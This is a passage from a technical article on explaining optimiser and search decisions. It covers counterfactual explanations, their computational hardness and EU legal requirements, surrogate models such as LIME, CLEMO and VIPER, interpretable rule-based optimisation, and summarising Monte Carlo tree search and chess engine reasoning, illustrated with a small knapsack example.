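If the value of A rises to exactly 14, A ties with B and C, so the optimiser may still leave it out. Kurtz and colleagues define three kinds of counterfactual that treat such cases differently. Let p be the present numbers in the problem and q a changed version of them. H is the set of changes that the user allows, D is the set of solutions the user wants (here, loads that contain A), and Best(q) is the set of all best solutions under q. A change q in H is then

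- a weak counterfactual if Best(q) ∩ D is not empty, so at least one best solution is in D;
- a strong counterfactual if Best(q) ⊆ D, so every best solution is in D;
- a relative counterfactual if some feasible solution in D has a value under q of at least α times the best value under p, where the user chooses α.

The last definition is for problems that maximise a value. If the problem minimises a cost, "at least" becomes "at most". The explanation is the q closest to p.

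A value of 14 for A is therefore a weak counterfactual, and any value above 14 is a strong one. There is no smallest strong counterfactual here, because 14.1 works, 14.01 works, and so on. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing only whole numbers, which makes the answer 15. For a relative counterfactual with α at 0.8, a load with A has to be worth at least 11.2, so raising A's value to 11.2 is enough. The optimiser would still prefer B and C, worth 14, so a relative counterfactual helps only if the decision-maker will accept a lower value.

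These differences matter to a supplier who cuts its price because of an explanation. A strong counterfactual guarantees that the programme's optimiser will then choose the product, provided nothing else has changed. If the counterfactual is weak, the optimiser may still choose an equally good basket without the product.

### Why the smallest change is hard to find

Checking a proposed change is no harder than solving the original problem a few times. You can check a weak counterfactual by solving the changed problem twice, once as it stands and once with A forced in, and seeing whether the best values are equal. For a strong counterfactual, you also need to confirm that the best load without A is worth less.

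Finding the smallest change is sometimes easy too. If only the value of A may change, the answer is the difference in value between the best load and the best load with A, which is 14 − 10 = 4. If only the weight limit may change, in whole kilograms, a program can try 9 and 11, then 8 and 12, and so on.

Deciding whether any counterfactual exists gets much harder when many weights can change at once. Engelhardt and colleagues proved that the problem is then complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, even if the changes affect only one constraint. This means it is among the hardest problems in that class, which most complexity theorists believe contains problems harder than any in NP. As in NP, every "yes" has a short certificate, but checking it quickly may require the power to solve any NP problem in a single step. Here the certificate consists of the new weights and a load that contains A. The checker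 still has to show that no other load is better, which can be as hard as the original problem.

The proof uses a contest in which one person removes up to k items and another packs the most valuable load they can from the rest. The question is whether the first person can keep the value of that load below a given target. In the packing problem, removing B cuts the best value from 14 to 10, so one removal is enough for a target of 11 but not for a target of 10. Mathematicians already knew that this question was complete for Σ₂ᵖ. Making an item too heavy for the bag has the same effect as removing it, so a method that finds counterfactuals by changing weights could also answer this question.

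Engelhardt and colleagues also built an exact method for changes to one constraint. In terms of the packing problem, it works like this:

1. Pick a value that the new best load might have.
2. Find the smallest change that lets a load with A and that value fit in the bag.
3. Look for a more valuable load that would also fit after the change. If there is one, add a rule that it must not fit, and return to step 2.
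4. Repeat for the other possible values and keep the smallest change. Stop early if no remaining value can lead to a smaller one.

They tested the method on 960 cases with 10 to 40 items, in which each number in the constraint could change by up to 5%. It found the smallest change in 668 cases and showed that no allowed change would work in 250. It ran out of time after ten hours in the other 42, all of which had 30 or 40 items. When a counterfactual existed, the weights had to change by only 0.25% on average. Errors in the data could easily be larger than that, so it would be more honest to tell the user that the options were nearly tied.

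*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, October 2026) describes a faster method. It generates many random versions of the problem, checks which are weak counterfactuals, and trains a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, to separate those from the rest. Each question is whether a particular solution would still be feasible. (Other researchers use decision trees to imitate the optimiser itself.) In each promising branch, the program finds the version closest to the original problem, checks it by solving it, and tries to move it closer still.

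On 125 packing problems where both methods found an answer, the new method took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 for the exact method. The median size of the change was 37 for the new method and 36 for the exact one. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the new method could use fractional changes. The new method also found no counterfactual in 13 cases where the exact method had found one.

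The program checks each answer, so the user can trust that the suggested change would have been enough, within a small numerical tolerance. But the program can't guarantee that no smaller change would have been enough, and people are likely to assume this too. An applicant who learns that an extra €3,000 of income would have changed the result may not realise that €1,000 would have been enough. If the program finds no counterfactual, that isn't evidence that the decision was inevitable.

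Machine-learning models pose similar difficulties. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, reviewed the known results and found that the closest counterfactual is easy to compute for a single decision tree but hard for neural networks and most combinations of models. They also proved that, for neural networks with yes-or-no inputs, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP (which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly). These are worst-case results. Artelt and colleagues suggest that settling for a useful counterfactual instead of the closest one may be reasonable, but that regulators and companies need to consider whether it is good enough for a given application.

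### What European law requires

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people can demand after an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

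The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is plausible but doesn't match what was done. The court added that it might be sufficient to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

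Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck had already connected the GDPR with counterfactuals for optimised decisions in 2021, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*. According to Kurtz and colleagues, the 2021 method changes only the numbers in the objective and produces weak counterfactuals. Someone who makes the suggested change could therefore end up in a tie and be refused again.

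Optimised decisions also raise a difficulty that credit scores usually don't. A lender can score each applicant separately, but a hospital that schedules operations has to weigh patients against each other. If a patient asks why their operation isn't earlier, the reason may be that someone else's was more urgent. The smallest change that would have made it earlier might then be to the other patient's data, which the hospital shouldn't disclose and the person asking can't alter. If the hospital considers changes only to that person's own data, it may find none that would have been enough.

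The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when a decision that relied on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. The proposal didn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but the right covers only high-risk systems, so its scope would be unclear until the classification rules applied.

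Article 86 may not apply to every optimiser, because the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place some mathematical optimisation systems outside the Act's definition of AI. The GDPR has no such exclusion, because its right depends on whether an automated decision used personal data and significantly affected someone, whatever kind of program made it.

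## Can a simpler model stand in for the optimiser?

Someone who has watched the packing program might summarise it as "A goes in whenever the bag can hold at least 6 kg." (A weighs 6 kg and is worth 10, while B and C each weigh 5 kg and are worth 7.) This rule correctly predicts whether A is packed at eleven of the twelve whole-kilogram limits from 5 to 16. Like the value-per-kilogram rule, it fails only at 10 kg, so a user who asks why A is missing from that bag gets a rule under which A should be there. Testing the rule on limits up to 100 kg would raise its accuracy from 92% to 99%, but it would still be wrong about the bag the user asked about.

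A surrogate model is a simple, readable imitation of the optimiser. When fitted to many decisions, it mostly learns the general pattern, but people tend to ask about decisions that surprise them, which are often exceptions to that pattern.

### Copying the system near one decision

One remedy is to fit the surrogate only to cases like the one in question, as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does. Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, set out how it works:

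1. Make many slightly altered copies, z₁ to z_N, of the original case z₀.
2. Run the system h on each copy and record its output, h(zᵢ).
3. Give each copy an influence wᵢ = exp(−d(zᵢ, z₀)² / ν²). Here d is the distance from the original case, and ν sets how quickly influence fades with distance.
4. Choose the simple model g, often a weighted sum of the inputs, that minimises

Σ wᵢ × ℓ(g(zᵢ), h(zᵢ)) + Ω(g)

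The function ℓ measures the error on one case, for example as a squared difference. Ω penalises complexity. In LIME, Ω is 0 if g uses at most K inputs and infinite otherwise, so the user limits the length of the explanation by choosing K.

For the packing problem, suppose the copies change the weight limit by 1 or 2 kg, with ν set to 2. In the table, 1 means the optimiser packs the item and 0 means it leaves the item out. The last row comes from fitting a straight line to each item's column.

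| Limit (kg) | Influence | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction at 10 | | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

When its predictions are rounded to whole items, the surrogate picks A and B, which together weigh 11 kg and don't fit. Its line for A is also flat, because A goes in just as often when the limit is below 10 kg as when it is above. A user would conclude that the limit has no effect on A, although raising or lowering it from 10 kg by 1 kg puts A in the bag.

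Setting ν to 1 gives the nearer copies more influence, and the surrogate then correctly predicts B and C. But the line for A stays flat, because a straight line can't rise in both directions from 10 kg. So a local surrogate can predict the decision correctly and still be wrong about what would change it.

### Making the predictions agree with each other

A surrogate for an optimiser usually has to predict several quantities, such as the total value and the amount of each item. Fitting a separate model to each one ignores the constraints that connect them. Otto and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of maximising x₁ + x₂ subject to 4x₁ + ax₂ ≤ 10, where x₁ and x₂ cannot be negative. In their example a is 4.1, and the user wants to know how the solution depends on a.

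Separate linear fits to a small sample gave x₁ ≈ 0.11a and x₂ ≈ 0.59a. At a = 4.1, these predict x₁ ≈ 0.45 and x₂ ≈ 2.42, which makes the left side of the constraint 11.7, or 17% over the limit. The fits also favour x₂, whereas the true solution is x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 0, because each unit of x₁ uses less of the limit. Finally, they imply that x₂ grows as a rises, although a higher a makes x₂ less attractive.

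Otto and colleagues' method, CLEMO, fits all the models together. Let θ stand for the numbers in the problem, g_x(θ) for the predicted solution and g_f(θ) for the predicted objective value. The predictions are coherent if they meet two conditions:

- f(g_x(θ); θ) = g_f(θ), so the predicted value is what the predicted solution would really be worth;
- g_x(θ) ∈ X(θ), so the predicted solution is feasible.

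CLEMO adds a penalty, or regulariser, to the prediction error for each sampled problem:

R = λ₁ × (g_f(θ) − f(g_x(θ); θ))² + λ₂ × δ(g_x(θ), X(θ))

Here δ is the total amount by which the predicted solution breaks the constraints, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the two kinds of incoherence. The conditions are penalties rather than strict requirements because a simple model that meets them in every sample may not exist.

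Otto and colleagues also prove that separate linear fits automatically meet the value condition if the numbers in the objective stay fixed. In the packing example, the amounts predicted at 10 kg are worth 10 × 0.70 + 7 × 0.65 + 7 × 0.30 = 13.65, and a line fitted directly to the value of the best load gives the same value.

A coherent surrogate can still be unfaithful. A surrogate that always predicted an empty bag worth 0 would be perfectly coherent, and so would one that predicted A alone, worth 10, for the 10 kg bag. The penalty can rule out explanations that contradict the problem, but only the prediction error measures how closely the surrogate matches what the optimiser does.

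Otto and colleagues compared CLEMO with separate LIME-style fits on three kinds of problem. Lower numbers are better, and the scales differ from row to row.

| Problem | Constraint breaches, separate fits | Constraint breaches, CLEMO | Prediction error, separate fits | Prediction error, CLEMO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knapsack (four types) | 5.49 to 9.90 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 437 to 1,111 | 479 to 1,241 |
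| Shortest path | 54.55 | 21.08 | 648 | 646 |
| Vehicle routing | 802.55 | 780.26 | 1,207 | 1,198 |

Packing problems like the one with the bag are called knapsack problems. On 40 of these, with 25 items each, CLEMO cut the breaches by more than 99%. The paper reports in its text that this raised the prediction error by roughly 20%, but its own figures show 10 to 12%. That is a reasonable trade-off, but the test allowed the solver to split items, so it avoided the sudden switches between whole items that cause the trouble at 10 kg.

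The routing test planned trips for four vehicles and 16 customers using a heuristic, an approximate method that doesn't guarantee the best plan. CLEMO reduced the breaches by less than 3%. Otto and colleagues call the result significantly more coherent, but a user would see almost as many impossible predictions as before. The explanation's main finding was that total cost depends mostly on the distance to customers far from the depot, which a dispatcher could probably have guessed.

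The knapsack test also included a decision tree. Its prediction error was 7 to 20% lower than that of the linear fits, but it broke the constraints about four times as much. Someone who chose a surrogate by accuracy alone would have picked the tree, even though its predictions were most often impossible to carry out.

CLEMO does not solve LIME's problem of unstable explanations either. Otto and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times and scored, from 0 to 5, how consistently the five most important inputs kept the same order. CLEMO's average scores for the four types of knapsack ranged from 2.3 to 3.4, about the same as for the separate linear fits.

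### Copying the whole system

A global surrogate imitates a system on all its cases. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced a widely used method, VIPER, which turns a trained agent into a decision tree. The method applies to agents that have learned by trial and error which action to take in each situation. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents at once, describes the procedure:

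1. Let the current tree act, and record the situations it meets. (In the first round, the agent itself acts.)
2. Look up what the agent would have done in each situation, and add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample in which situations appear more often if a bad choice there would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample and start again. After several rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

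Letting the tree act matters because its mistakes can lead to situations that the agent would never have reached. For the third step, VIPER weights each situation s by V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all available actions. V(s) is the agent's expected total reward from that point on, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action.

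Wrongly taking A loses 14 − 10 = 4 for a 10 kg bag, and wrongly leaving it out loses 17 − 14 = 3 for an 11 kg bag. VIPER would therefore give the exception at 10 kg only slightly more weight than its neighbours. The best tree with a single test would still check whether the limit is at least 6 kg. A tree with three tests (at least 6 kg, at least 10 kg and at least 11 kg) can correctly predict whether A goes in at every whole-kilogram limit.

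Real agents need many more questions than that. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone can trace the path through a VIPER tree that led to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree to predict what it will do. Its trees may also be larger than necessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

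How far to trust such a tree as an explanation also depends on whether the tree makes the decisions. If a company replaces the agent with the tree, the tree's questions are the true reasons for each action. But a tree that only imitates an agent still in control may be wrong about any particular action.

A single decision tree can exactly imitate a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. The algorithm in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) finds the smallest tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input.

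*Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) explains that finding that tree is NP-hard, and that its depth can reach the combined depth of all the forest's trees. Ten trees with three levels of questions each could need a single tree with thirty levels. In the method's original tests on six datasets, pruning made the trees much simpler without making their predictions worse. But pruning also removes the guarantee that the tree always agrees with the forest, so the reader again has a simple model that only probably matches it.

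A tree that imitates an optimiser is also limited by its number of end points, or leaves, because each leaf returns only one plan. There are about a billion possible loads for 30 items. Even if only a thousand of them are ever the best, a tree that always matches the optimiser needs at least a thousand leaves.

### Outside the range of the data

Suppose a courier has only ever used bags with limits between 11 and 16 kg. The rule "A always goes in" matches the optimiser perfectly for those bags, so no test on the courier's records could reveal that it fails for a 10 kg bag.

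In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in simplified neural networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing computer code. They then simplified the networks' internal states, for example by grouping similar ones. The simplified networks consistently matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on systematically different examples.

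The simplified version sometimes failed on new examples that the original network handled. In other cases it did better than the original, which may be harder to notice. Someone who studied only the simplified version would then think that the network had learned a general rule when it had not.

Close agreement with a system also does not show that a surrogate has captured what makes the system good at its task. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compared three ways of predicting medical insurance costs: a neural network, a linear model trained to imitate the network, and a linear model trained directly on the data. The scores are R², the share of the variation a model accounts for.

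| Model | Match with the network | Match with real costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | | 0.87 |
| Linear imitation of the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model trained on the data | | 0.78 |

The imitation agreed closely with the network but predicted real costs worse than an equally simple model built without the network. This is a little strange, because if the network's errors had no linear relationship with the inputs, the best linear imitation of the network would, given enough data, also be the best linear model of the costs. The gap therefore suggests that the imitation reproduced systematic errors from the network, or that the sample was small enough for chance to matter.

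In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear imitation's fidelity, or how closely it matched the network, was about 0.65 in both that range and the highest-income tenth, but fell to 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth. The imitation predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the highest tenth. So a fidelity score from one range may not hold in another, and even where it does, it doesn't show which of the two models predicts more accurately.

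For an optimiser, the equivalent of real costs is the objective, which is easy to check. We can test whether the load a surrogate predicts fits, and calculate its value. A report on a surrogate could therefore include, alongside fidelity, how often its predicted solutions are feasible and how much value the feasible ones lose.

### Explaining the stand-in instead

Some methods train a machine-learning model to imitate the optimiser, then use attribution scores such as SHAP to explain that model. The University of Surrey announced work along these lines in 2026. AlphaGalileo's *We trust AI with life and death decisions* describes the study, by Wolfgang Garn in the *Annals of Operations Research*, and says that the method "shows which constraints mattered most".

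Garn's study uses the knapsack problem. It trains machine-learning models to solve it and applies explanation methods to those models. The explanations can therefore show which inputs a trained model relies on, but an optimiser may reach the same load for other reasons. Suppose that in the courier's records, bags with higher limits also cost more. A model could learn to predict the load from the price of the bag, and an attribution score would correctly report that price was decisive for the model. The optimiser never sees the price. (Rudin suspects a similar mistake in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.)

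The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* treats having many equally accurate models as an opportunity, because people can choose the simplest or fairest one. That makes sense when choosing a model to use, but it is a problem when explaining a system already in use, because the most readable model may rely on factors the system doesn't use.

The wording of such explanations can mislead too. One of the announcement's examples, for a delivery drone, is "battery limits were prioritised over delivery value". If the battery limit is a constraint, the optimiser picks the most valuable load that meets the limit, without trading one off against the other. An operator who believed the explanation might look for a setting that gives value more priority, when no such setting exists.

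Engineers face a similar problem with a different kind of surrogate. A simulation of the air flowing around a wing can be very slow, so they train a fast model, called an emulator, to predict its results. Emulators are built for speed and may be as hard to interpret as the simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, recommend using explanation methods to check emulators and learn about the systems behind them, but warn that an emulator adds another layer of uncertainty and assumptions. An attribution score simplifies the emulator's behaviour, the emulator approximates the simulation, and the simulation approximates the real wing.

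People can usually test a simpler model's explanation of an optimiser's decision by changing the input named in the explanation and solving the original problem again. For example, if the explanation for a load is the price of the bag, but the load stays the same whatever the bag costs, then price was not the reason.

The fast search for counterfactuals by Goerigk and colleagues works this way, with a decision tree that suggests changes and a solver that checks them. The tree's design affected the size of the changes found. On packing problems, the median size was 37 with their special tree, 43 with an ordinary decision tree that had the same checks and refinements, 57 with an ordinary tree without the refinements, and 77 with random sampling alone.

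The special tree's advantage comes from testing whether a particular load would still be feasible, which determines the optimiser's choice. An ordinary tree tests only one number at a time, such as the weight of an item. On problems about where to put facilities, the special tree found closer answers when the user wanted a certain site closed, but the ordinary tree did slightly better and was much faster when the user wanted a site opened.

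### Letting the simple rule decide

If a simple rule makes the decision itself, the rule is a faithful explanation of that decision, but its decisions may be worse than the optimiser's. Rudin recommends this approach for machine-learning models, and Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) developed a version of it for optimisation in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*.

They assume that someone has to solve similar problems repeatedly, such as planning the same journey under different traffic conditions. Their method chooses a small decision tree together with a ready-made solution for each leaf, to get the best average result over the situations the planner expects. People can then look up the solution by answering a few questions.

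The packing problem shows how much value this loses. Suppose all twelve limits from 5 to 16 kg are equally likely, and each leaf holds one load, which must fit every bag it applies to. The last column shows how much of the gap between one fixed load and the true optimum each rule closes. Goerigk and Hartisch use the same measure.

| Leaves | Best rule | Total value over 12 bags | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
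| 1 | Always B | 84 | 0% |
| 2 | B below 11 kg, A and B from 11 kg | 144 | 70% |
| 3 | B at 5 kg, A from 6 to 10 kg, A and B from 11 kg | 159 | 87% |
| 4 | As with 3 leaves, but all three items at 16 kg | 166 | 95% |
| 5 | As with 4 leaves, but B and C at 10 kg | 170 | 100% |

The best rules with three and four leaves both put A in the 10 kg bag. The statement "A goes in from 6 to 10 kg" was false of the optimiser, but it becomes true and complete if the rule replaces the optimiser. The 10 kg bag is then worth 10 instead of 14. A manager can see that loss before adopting the rule and decide whether to accept it.

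Goerigk and Hartisch report that using interpretable rules loses "only a few percentage points", but this figure depends on what the rules are compared with. On artificial road networks, their four-leaf rules came within about three points of a planner who could choose freely among four routes. This comparison leaves out the loss from being limited to four routes, which is most of the total loss.

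The loss against the true optimum was much greater on real traffic data from Chicago, which consisted of 4,363 snapshots taken over 46 days. For journeys in new conditions, rules with four leaves closed 17.6% of the gap and rules with two leaves closed 12.1%. Most of the two-leaf rules depended on the traffic on a single stretch of road, often along the shore of Lake Michigan. Four-leaf rules that used only the day and time, which would be easiest for a driver to use, closed just 2.7% of the gap. These percentages don't show how many minutes a driver would lose. If one fixed route is nearly as fast as the best one on most days, even a rule that closes little of the gap may be good enough.

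A rule can do better if it fixes only the main features of a solution and leaves the details to the user. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules of this kind. For a journey, a rule might name the districts to drive through but not the streets. On the Chicago street network with artificial traffic, a four-leaf rule of this kind closed 86% of the gap in new conditions, compared with 40% for a rule that fixed the whole route.

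These figures assume that the user always finds the best route through the named districts, and they depend heavily on that assumption. In an extreme case from the same tests, the whole map was a single district, so the rule allowed every route. It scored 100% because the imaginary user solved the entire problem. Goerigk and colleagues did not test the rules with people, but they acknowledge that vaguer instructions demand more of the user and that someone unfamiliar with the area might do worse with them.

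*Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation* (2026) divides a budget using short weighted sums of a few inputs and finds them a workable alternative to trees. A weighted sum can give a different plan for every situation, while a tree with four leaves can give only four. But it suits budgets, which can change gradually, better than choices about whole items, which are either included or left out.

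Another approach keeps the optimiser and changes its objective. In the framework that *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* builds on, a solution counts as explainable if it resembles the solutions that people used in similar situations in the past. The system minimises

α × cost + (1 − α) × difference from past solutions

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the original objective matters. The planner can then justify a decision by pointing to precedents. To do so, somebody has to decide which features make two situations similar. Choosing the best small set of features is a hard problem in itself (the paper proves it NP-complete), but in tests on realistic route-finding problems a very small set was usually enough.

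For the 10 kg bag, the nearest precedents might be a 9 kg bag that held A and an 11 kg bag that held A and B. One way to measure the difference between two loads is to count the items that are in one but not the other. A alone differs from the precedents by 0 and 1, a total of 1. B and C together differ from them by 3 and 2, a total of 5. B and C are worth 4 more than A but also differ by 4 more, so the system packs A if α is below 1/2 and B and C if it is above. If it packs A, "we did much the same with the 9 kg and 11 kg bags" is a faithful explanation, because resemblance to those bags did determine the choice. But the customer would not learn from it that a load worth 4 more was available.

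## Can a search over many futures be summarised truthfully?

When a chess program recommends a move, it usually also shows its principal line, which consists of the move, the opponent's best reply, the program's best answer to that, and so on. The line is short and easy to play through on a board. But it is only one path through a tree that may contain millions of positions, and the reason for the move may lie on a different path.

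Suppose White's king is shut in behind its own pawns. White can either push one of those pawns to give the king an escape square or capture a Black pawn. Black can then check the king with a rook or make a quiet move. The table gives White's advantage, measured in pawns.

| White's move | Black checks with the rook | Black makes a quiet move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make an escape square | +1 | 0 |
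| Capture a pawn | Checkmate, White loses | +1 |

White should make the escape square, and Black's best reply is the quiet move, so the principal line is "escape square, quiet move, level position". White makes the escape square to prevent the checkmate, which therefore doesn't appear in the line. Going only by this line, a reader might even prefer the capture, because the same quiet reply would then leave White a pawn ahead.

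A proof that the escape square is best needs three of the four results: those of both replies to the escape square, which together show that White gets at least 0, and the checkmate, which rules out the capture. The proof grows quickly with depth. If each player always has 35 legal moves, a typical number in chess, a proof covering two moves by each side has to include about 2,400 final positions. At three moves each, it has to include about 85,700, and the principal line ends in only one of them.

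One way to find out what White's move prevents is to check what would happen if White passed. Here, Black would give checkmate. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) lists a comparison with passing as future work, but for positions in which a player would be better off not moving.

Summaries also tend to leave out uncertainty and the branches that the search never examined. In the packing example, the bag holds 10 kg. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 10, while B and C weigh 5 kg and are worth 7 each. The tree search chose to pack A after 5,000 trials, only one of which left A out. The summary "Taking A averaged 10 and leaving it out averaged 7" is correct, but a reader who also saw the number of trials, 4,999 against 1, would know not to rely on the 7. Even the complete record doesn't contain the best load, B and C,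 because the search never tried it.

### Describing a recorded search

Kowalski and colleagues built a program that explains moves in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, by putting statistics from the search into ready-made sentences. It separates proofs from estimates by recording the best and worst results still possible from each position. In one game, the chosen move had an average result equivalent to a 73% chance of winning, but the search had already proved that it would win within two turns. Someone who saw only the average would have thought the game was still undecided.

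Another example comes from Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. The generated text describes the position as balanced and gives the chosen move a 55% chance of winning, but it also describes 89 other moves as highly likely wins. The chosen move had 1,111 of the 4,671 trials, which left an average of 16 for each of the other 220 moves. Many of the 89 had probably just won a few random games. The text correctly states that the program didn't choose the move for its estimated chance of winning. The program used a different statistic, which also counts trials in which the same move came later in the game.

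A user may have a more specific question than "why this move?". An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built a system for dispatchers who assign passengers to minibuses. The dispatcher fills in a template, such as "Why wasn't [passenger] assigned to [another vehicle]?". The program translates the question into computation tree logic, a notation for statements about branching futures. For example,

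AG(estimated time ≤ requested time + allowed delay)

means that the passenger is on time at every point in every future. The program checks this against the recorded tree and puts the result into another template. If the search has barely explored the alternative vehicle, the dispatcher can request more trials from that point.

In the paper's main example, the explanation is that the passenger may be late, with a delay of 19 to 27 minutes (23 on average), and that the vehicle misses the desired time in about 10% of cases. The 23-minute average seems to cover only the late cases. If the passenger is on time in the others, the average delay over all cases is about 2 minutes, but a passenger could easily expect to be 23 minutes late. The 10% is a share of the situations in the search tree. It may differ from the probability of being late, because Monte Carlo tree search deliberately gives some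 branches more trials than others.

In a study with 82 participants, people used a five-point scale to rate these explanations higher than either a map or a picture of the search tree for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. The study did not test whether participants understood the decision correctly.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that accepts questions in the user's own words. A language model matches each question about a decision to one of 26 types and writes the logical formula. Ordinary code then calculates the answer from the tree, and a language model puts it into words. On 620 test questions, 72% of the answers passed an automatic check of factual consistency, compared with 42% for GPT-4o alone. But people had to write the question types, variables and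 calculations for this transport problem, and a different problem would need new ones.

Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid that work. Their system gives the recorded tree to a language model, Llama 3.3, without any logic in between:

1. The language model works out what the question is about, including the situation and the action.
2. A set of rules, with a person's help, determines whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer.
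3. If it doesn't, the planner runs more trials from the relevant point in the tree.
4. The language model writes an explanation from the statistics.

Lu and colleagues tested it on 21 questions about FrozenLake, the toy problem with slippery ice. The language model identified the right situation in 20 cases but the right action in only 15. Fifteen of the 21 explanations passed every keyword check, meaning they mentioned the agent's choice, the risk and the action the user asked about. The researchers did not evaluate the extra trials separately.

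A keyword check can't detect a wrong number. In the sample explanation, the user asks why the agent went left. The answer first gives a 34.1% risk as a reason not to move down, but a few lines later it lists that risk as 78.4% and the risk of moving left as 58.4%. If 34.1% were correct, moving down would be safer than the chosen move. The answer also omits the fourth possible move without explanation. And it presents "risk avoidance" as a motive, although standard Monte Carlo tree search has no separate rule about risk and uses only average results and visit counts.

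The logic-based systems would probably not have made the numerical mistake, because code calculates their figures. A program could have the same advantage without 26 types of question if it let the language model choose which statistics to discuss and then inserted the numbers itself.

Running more trials before explaining a decision creates a different problem, because the new evidence played no part in that decision. For example, after more trials from "leave A out", an explanation could correctly say that B and C are the better load. But the only truthful answer to "why did it pack A?" would be that the first search stopped too early.

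### Putting chess strategy into words

A player who follows a faithful description of a strategy should make the engine's moves. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used this as a test in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*. They used Stockfish to build a tree of the best moves in a chess puzzle, with up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns, and had a language model describe it. A player then tried the puzzle with the description. At each of the opponent's turns, the researchers tried three replies and continued with the one the player handled worst. The score was Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning from the final position.

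OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.813 with a description of the strategy and 0.851 with the tree, while perfect play scored 0.877. Cui and colleagues call putting the strategy into words "beneficial but lossy". A list of the ideas in the puzzle, such as "fork", did not help o3 (0.611), presumably because o3 couldn't work out from it what to play.

They also tested 30 students on puzzles from a chess book and used the book's printed solutions as the human-written descriptions. The best possible score was 0.722.

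| Description | Engine's preferred reply only | Worst of three replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Written by a person | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |

The students did better with o3's descriptions when the opponent always followed the principal line, and better with the human-written ones when the opponent could deviate. The gaps of 0.02 to 0.03 are small compared with the variation in the scores, but they suggest the human descriptions covered more of the opponent's replies outside the principal line. When o3 was the player, it did better with its own descriptions in both tests, so a language model isn't a reliable substitute for human readers here.

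This test measures whether people can learn what to play from a description. The description "Make an escape square, and if the rook checks, move the king there" would get full marks even though it doesn't mention the checkmate.

### Explaining why one move is better

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested reasons instead of instructions. A motif is a feature that a position either has or lacks, such as a trapped bishop. If it really explains why one move is better than another, it should be present in the good positions that follow the better move and absent from the worse ones. The test works like this:

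1. Take a position from a master game in which the best move gives a modest advantage and another move does not.
2. Use Stockfish to continue the game in several ways after each move, and collect the resulting positions. Those that keep the advantage are positives, and those that follow the weaker move are negatives.
3. Show a language model four of each and ask for motifs, written as short programs that return true or false.
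4. Run each motif on 24 positions that the language model has not seen: eight positives, eight negatives and eight "nearby negatives".

A nearby negative follows the better move and the early part of a good continuation, but the player then makes a mistake and loses the advantage, so it looks much like a positive. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true of both the positives and the nearby negatives, but false of the ordinary negatives. The pawn showed which move Black had played but not why the move was good.

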